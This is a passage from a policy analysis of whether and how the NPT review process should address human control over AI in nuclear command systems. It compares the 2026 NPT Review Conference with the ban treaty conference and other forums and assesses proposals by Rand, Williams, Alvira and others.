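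None of these publications gives a complete list of the actions that are "critical" under the 2022 pledge. But Saltini's principle could supply a test, under which an action would be critical if an error in it could change the leader's decision and nobody was likely to catch the error in time. Declaring an attack real would then be critical almost everywhere. Merging sensor data would be critical in a state that relied on one merged picture, but perhaps not in a state where officers also saw the separate satellite and radar reports. Governments could accept this test without publishing the details of their systems, but each would still decide for itself which of its actions were critical.

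## Should the NPT deal with AI in nuclear command at all?

Specialists disagree about whether governments should use the NPT review process to negotiate more specific promises of human control. Its meetings bring the five nuclear-weapon states together with 186 other states, but any party can block an outcome, and the parties already disagree about much older questions.

### The case for a separate forum

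Rand (2024) gave the clearest warning against using the NPT to address AI, in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, a commentary on that year's preparatory session in Geneva. Many participants had called for more discussion of AI, and some hoped that a shared interest in limiting its risks would help hostile governments cooperate on other matters.

Rand feared the opposite, mainly because of issue linkage, in which a government refuses to settle one question until it gets something on another. Russia had repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States, saying it could not separate them from the war in Ukraine. Similarly, a state that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack may want AI software that speeds up its response. It could then refuse to discuss its command systems until its rival gave up the missiles it feared, and neither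 problem would be solved.

Rand also worried that vague talk about revolutionary technology would encourage an arms race, and that diplomats would discuss AI in closed meetings without the experts who understand it. The proposed alternative is a separate group modelled on the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would start with narrow subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, and leave nuclear command for later. Its findings could eventually inform NPT meetings.

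That model has a mixed record. Rand acknowledged that the experts had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. By 2025 most of the states involved had accepted a compromise phrase on human control, but only after years of talks devoted to that one subject. A nuclear group might be just as slow, and the states with nuclear weapons would first have to join it. Russia told the UN in October 2025 that those states should lead any such discussion, so it would probably resist a group in which everyone had an equal say.

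*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is more pessimistic about agreements in any forum, because limits on AI would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. It recommends that states reduce the risks in their own systems, for example by choosing uses that leave time for human review and that they can isolate if something fails. The difficulty of verification is a strong argument against expecting a treaty with enforceable limits, but a weaker one against a political promise, which does not depend on inspections.

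### Did the 2026 conference prove Rand right?

Rand predicted that formal talks on AI might achieve nothing and, separately, that they might damage agreement on reducing nuclear risks. Evidence from the 2026 Review Conference supports the first prediction much better than the second.

The president removed the human-control clause from the drafts despite broad support for it. Sethi and Samudra report that the Non-Aligned group, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea were among those that endorsed some version of the clause, and that Cambodia said no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (October 2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

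Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, according to the same account. In 2025 it had complained at the UN that human control had no agreed definition. Diplomats can respond to that complaint by improving the definition, but the newer objection is harder to meet because rewording the clause would not make it necessary in Russia's view.

Sethi and Samudra infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for future negotiations. That would be the kind of linkage Rand feared. But the evidence for it is weak, because Russia is the only objector they name and they do not describe any state offering to trade human control for something else.

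There is even less evidence that the AI language damaged the conference. The clause had been dropped before the final text failed, and the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributed the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme, on which the United States apparently insisted. Later assessments describe deeper causes. Meier (2026) argues that the Iran dispute masked structural problems and that the whole review process is now in crisis. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, a November commentary for UNIDIR, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Sethi and Samudra say the treaty's structural problems have been worsening for decades, which is much longer than its parties have been discussing AI.

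Russia might have blocked the text if the president had kept the clause. So the conference showed that NPT parties can argue about AI without making a negotiation fail, but not that they can adopt anything on the subject.

An objection from one powerful state does not always keep language out of a draft. The Arms Control Association's *What the NPT RevCon Tells Us About the Nuclear Disarmament Deficit* reports that most parties insisted on keeping language against nuclear testing, despite strong American opposition. The language stayed in the last draft, which the United States said it was prepared to join. Supporters of the test ban had advantages that supporters of human control lacked, including a treaty, a working monitoring system and earlier NPT outcomes that endorsed the ban. Human control had never appeared in an adopted NPT document. This is a reason to keep proposing it, since phrases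 become harder to delete once diplomats are used to seeing them.

### A small place on a full agenda

Williams shares Rand's worry about an overloaded and polarised process but thinks the NPT risks irrelevance if it ignores new technology. She describes four ways in which technology affects the treaty:

- States that fall behind in conventional technology may rely more on nuclear weapons.
- States that fear a rival could destroy their nuclear forces may build new ones.
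- Techniques such as 3D printing may eventually make it easier to acquire the bomb.
- Most new technologies escape existing arms control, which relies on counting things and cannot easily count software.

The first two effects make disarmament under Article VI harder, and the third threatens the treaty's central purpose of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Williams therefore has a good case that emerging technologies are already NPT business. Her case is weaker for human control, which concerns how a state runs weapons it already has. The Stockholm Initiative similarly conceded in 2025 that managing these technologies does not directly implement Article VI.

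Williams made four recommendations in February 2024. The table shows how far governments had followed them by the end of the 2026 conference.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| All parties acknowledge that emerging technologies complicate the treaty | The last 2026 draft mentioned their "risks and benefits", but the parties did not adopt it |
| A science and technology working group, led jointly by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state | The conference did not create one |
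| Existing groups of states take up the subject | The Stockholm Initiative submitted a working paper in 2025 |
| The five nuclear-weapon states discuss it, and perhaps jointly promise a "human in the loop" | Each has endorsed human control in some form, but they have made no joint promise |

The clearest success was the recommendation that a few willing states could carry out by themselves. The working group would have been harder to arrange. Williams suggested Britain and Mexico as possible leaders, but in 2025 Britain voted against Mexico's General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. Their disagreement might be a reason to pair them, because a group led by two governments that agreed would persuade few others.

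A joint promise by the five nuclear-weapon states now looks like the easiest remaining step. Williams counted four of them as having made a commitment, alone or with others, and China has since affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The five would still have to agree on common wording, and their forum has struggled to agree on anything. If they did, a Review Conference would only need to take note of their statement, as the 2022 draft did with their leaders' statement on preventing nuclear war.

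### Starting with safeguards and civilian uses

In reply to Rand, Alvira accepts that AI could make NPT meetings more divisive, but warns that leaving it out for the sake of consensus would disconnect the treaty from the technologies that now shape nuclear risks. She adds that the review process helps to set norms and gives states without nuclear weapons a formal place to take part. She proposes starting with technical uses of AI, especially in safeguards on civil nuclear material.

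The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has far more data than its staff can easily examine. In 2021 it maintained over 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and its analysts still do much of their work on satellite images by hand. Software could flag images that show changes to a building, or translate and sort technical publications, and inspectors would then interpret the results. Alvira thinks all parties should want more efficient safeguards, and that cooperation here could prepare them for more sensitive subjects. She also proposes an independent group of experts and a formal mandate for the review process to assess new science and technology.

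Bailey Schiff and Diya Ashtakala, in their January 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network, argue that the focus on nuclear escalation has drawn attention away from the civilian uses of new technology. Power companies in France and South Korea and national laboratories in the United States already use AI in work on nuclear plants, for instance to diagnose mechanical faults. Schiff and Ashtakala wanted the 2026 conference to call for a technical dialogue on AI in verification, and they proposed a centre to train plant operators in developing countries. The centre would give many governments a practical benefit that they would not get from a promise about other countries' missiles.

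Some of this discussion took place before the conference. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) describes an online briefing in February on what AI could mean for disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The speakers included an IAEA official.

The 2025 preparatory session gives some support to the technical approach. Alvira reports that China opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in the chair's draft recommendations as poorly defined, while El Salvador and others wanted more about the benefits of the technology. The revised draft dropped "meaningful" and mentioned opportunities as well as risks, but still recommended that the nuclear-weapon states reaffirm human control over decisions to use their weapons. So language about benefits can help keep a human-control clause in a draft. However, the last 2026 draft kept a vague reference to benefits and left out human control.

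Safeguards are also a less neutral starting point than they seem, since the 2026 conference broke down over a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. If software had flagged a suspicious building in Iran, the Iranian government would surely have asked who trained the software and on what data. Alvira herself asks who would be accountable for errors, how the IAEA would protect confidential data, and what legal weight an AI-assisted finding would have. She also notes that many states without nuclear weapons are wary of stronger non-proliferation measures while disarmament is stalled.

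The two subjects also place demands on different governments. Human control requires the five nuclear-weapon states to explain their own practices, while most safeguards apply to other states. A programme that began with safeguards and postponed nuclear command would therefore suit those five states well. It might never reach the harder subject of nuclear command, because rules for software that monitors civil reactors, which inspectors already visit, would reveal little about secret military systems.

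Schiff and Ashtakala are right that delegations rarely discuss civilian uses of AI in NPT debates, but that does not mean escalation gets too much attention. The 2024 chair's summary had one sentence on AI, and a false alarm in a nuclear command system could do far more harm than a missed chance to run a power plant more efficiently. Their plan also has a practical problem, because they want France, the United Kingdom and the United States to promote it with the Vienna Group of Ten, whose members are mostly Western. Many delegations distrusted the three governments' 2022 paper on "responsible" practices and might distrust this plan for the same reason.

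### Does promising human control make nuclear weapons look acceptable?

Some supporters of disarmament worry instead that a government's promise to handle nuclear weapons carefully may persuade people that the weapons are safe in its hands, and so weaken the pressure to give them up.

The closest official version of this argument in the 2026 debate was about risk reduction in general. Sethi and Samudra report that the last draft referred to "strategic risk reduction", while earlier drafts had presented risk reduction as a step towards elimination. The New Agenda Coalition called the new approach "speculative". It feared that the nuclear-weapon states would attach more conditions to disarmament and make everyone wait for "so-called strategic stability".

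The argument also applies to human control, particularly when a nuclear-weapon state offers it as evidence of responsible behaviour. Yet many of the governments that want faster disarmament have also asked for human control, usually adding that it should apply only until the weapons are gone. The African Group's 2025 statement and that year's revised recommendations both use the phrase "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, and Mexico's General Assembly resolution has a similar condition. Asking for human control on those terms need not imply approval of the weapons.

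Like Article VI, the word "pending" sets no date for elimination, so a nuclear-weapon state could accept it and keep its arsenal for another fifty years. The word still makes it harder for that state to claim that others have accepted its weapons. That is a modest gain, but refusing to discuss human control would not bring disarmament any closer, and it would leave people at greater risk of accidental war in the meantime.

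The better version of the objection is that delegations have only four weeks at a Review Conference, and discussing human control leaves them less time to negotiate cuts to arsenals. A short clause repeating what the five nuclear-weapon states have already said would take little of that time, but a detailed code for command systems could take a great deal.

### What the ban treaty's parties agreed

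On 4 December 2026, a little over six months after the NPT conference failed, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also called for human control. That treaty, in force since 2021, bans its members from having or using nuclear weapons. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties' first review conference, held in New York, adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus.

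In the passage on AI, the treaty's 75 parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command, communication and early-warning systems could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. The parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control.

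Mexico connects this declaration with the earlier UN debate. It had drafted the General Assembly resolution, and one of its diplomats spoke about AI in nuclear weapons systems at a forum before the ban treaty conference, according to Karim (2026) in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. Participants there heard that AI in defence systems could give leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis.

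The declaration also answers the disarmament objection more firmly than the word "pending" does. According to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report, the declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The Associated Press reports that the parties called it imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. Nobody could reasonably read their call for human control as approval of nuclear weapons.

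All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Agreement was easier without them, because none of the 75 parties has a nuclear command system to change. Melissa Parke, head of the campaign group ICAN, argued that the conference had still influenced nuclear powers. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded its compensation law for test victims. The timing does not prove that the conference caused either decision, and both concern past tests rather than how these countries control their weapons today.

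The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement delivered at the conference, told parties to the ban treaty that the treaty was not an adequate response by itself and had not put enough pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states. The association urged the parties to demand that those states begin technical talks on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and dual-use military systems, and report regularly on their progress. That would mean raising the demand at meetings the nuclear-weapon states attend.

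The table compares four attempts to agree on human control by how many of the nine nuclear-armed states took part.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | Two | A joint sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nine | A broad resolution adopted by vote, with none of the nine in favour |
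| NPT Review Conference, May 2026 | Five | Clause deleted during negotiations; no outcome document |
| Ban treaty conference, December 2026 | None | A call for human control, adopted by consensus |

When states with nuclear weapons take part and everyone must agree, the text can be no stronger than the most reluctant state will accept. Without them, the other states can adopt any text they want but cannot carry it out. A General Assembly vote avoids the veto and records each government's position, though the losing side can ignore the result. Two leaders meeting in private may agree more easily, but other countries get no chance to ask what they meant.

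The best forum therefore depends on the purpose. The ban treaty conference and the General Assembly are good places to show that most countries expect human control. Russian and American officials have to take part if the aim is to find out what Russia means by a "decisive role" for people, or how many steps an American "human in the loop" has to approve. The NPT has an advantage for this because the five nuclear-weapon states already submit national reports to its meetings. Its main gap is India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which governments would need to reach some other way.

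There is a good case for giving the NPT a limited role. Its parties could adopt a short statement of principle and question the five nuclear-weapon states about their reports, while a smaller expert group worked on technical standards. Rand's warning is a good reason not to draft detailed rules for command systems at a Review Conference, but a much weaker objection to asking questions there.

### Openings before 2031

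The next review cycle opens in Vienna in July 2028 and ends with the 2031 Review Conference in New York. A working paper by the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative for the 2026 conference proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states report on their disarmament steps in 2028, ahead of a Review Conference then expected in 2030. The conference did not adopt this proposal, but other governments can repeat it and could also ask for the reports to include a section on AI in command systems.

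The five nuclear-weapon states could act sooner in their own forum, which France is due to chair next. They could hold the technical talks that the Arms Control Association wants, or make the joint promise that Williams suggested, without anyone else's permission.

Supporters of human control would also do well to propose specific wording in 2028 rather than wait for the last preparatory session. China objected to "meaningful" on 8 May 2025, one day before that review cycle's last preparatory session ended, which left almost no time to agree on other wording. If a government objects in 2028, diplomats will have nearly three years to agree on another phrase.

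All of this assumes that the nuclear-weapon states keep taking the meetings seriously. According to the United Nations account, the American delegate said in the closing session of the 2026 conference that "we may have witnessed the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process". If the United States lost interest, the NPT would lose much of its advantage over the ban treaty as a place to discuss human control.
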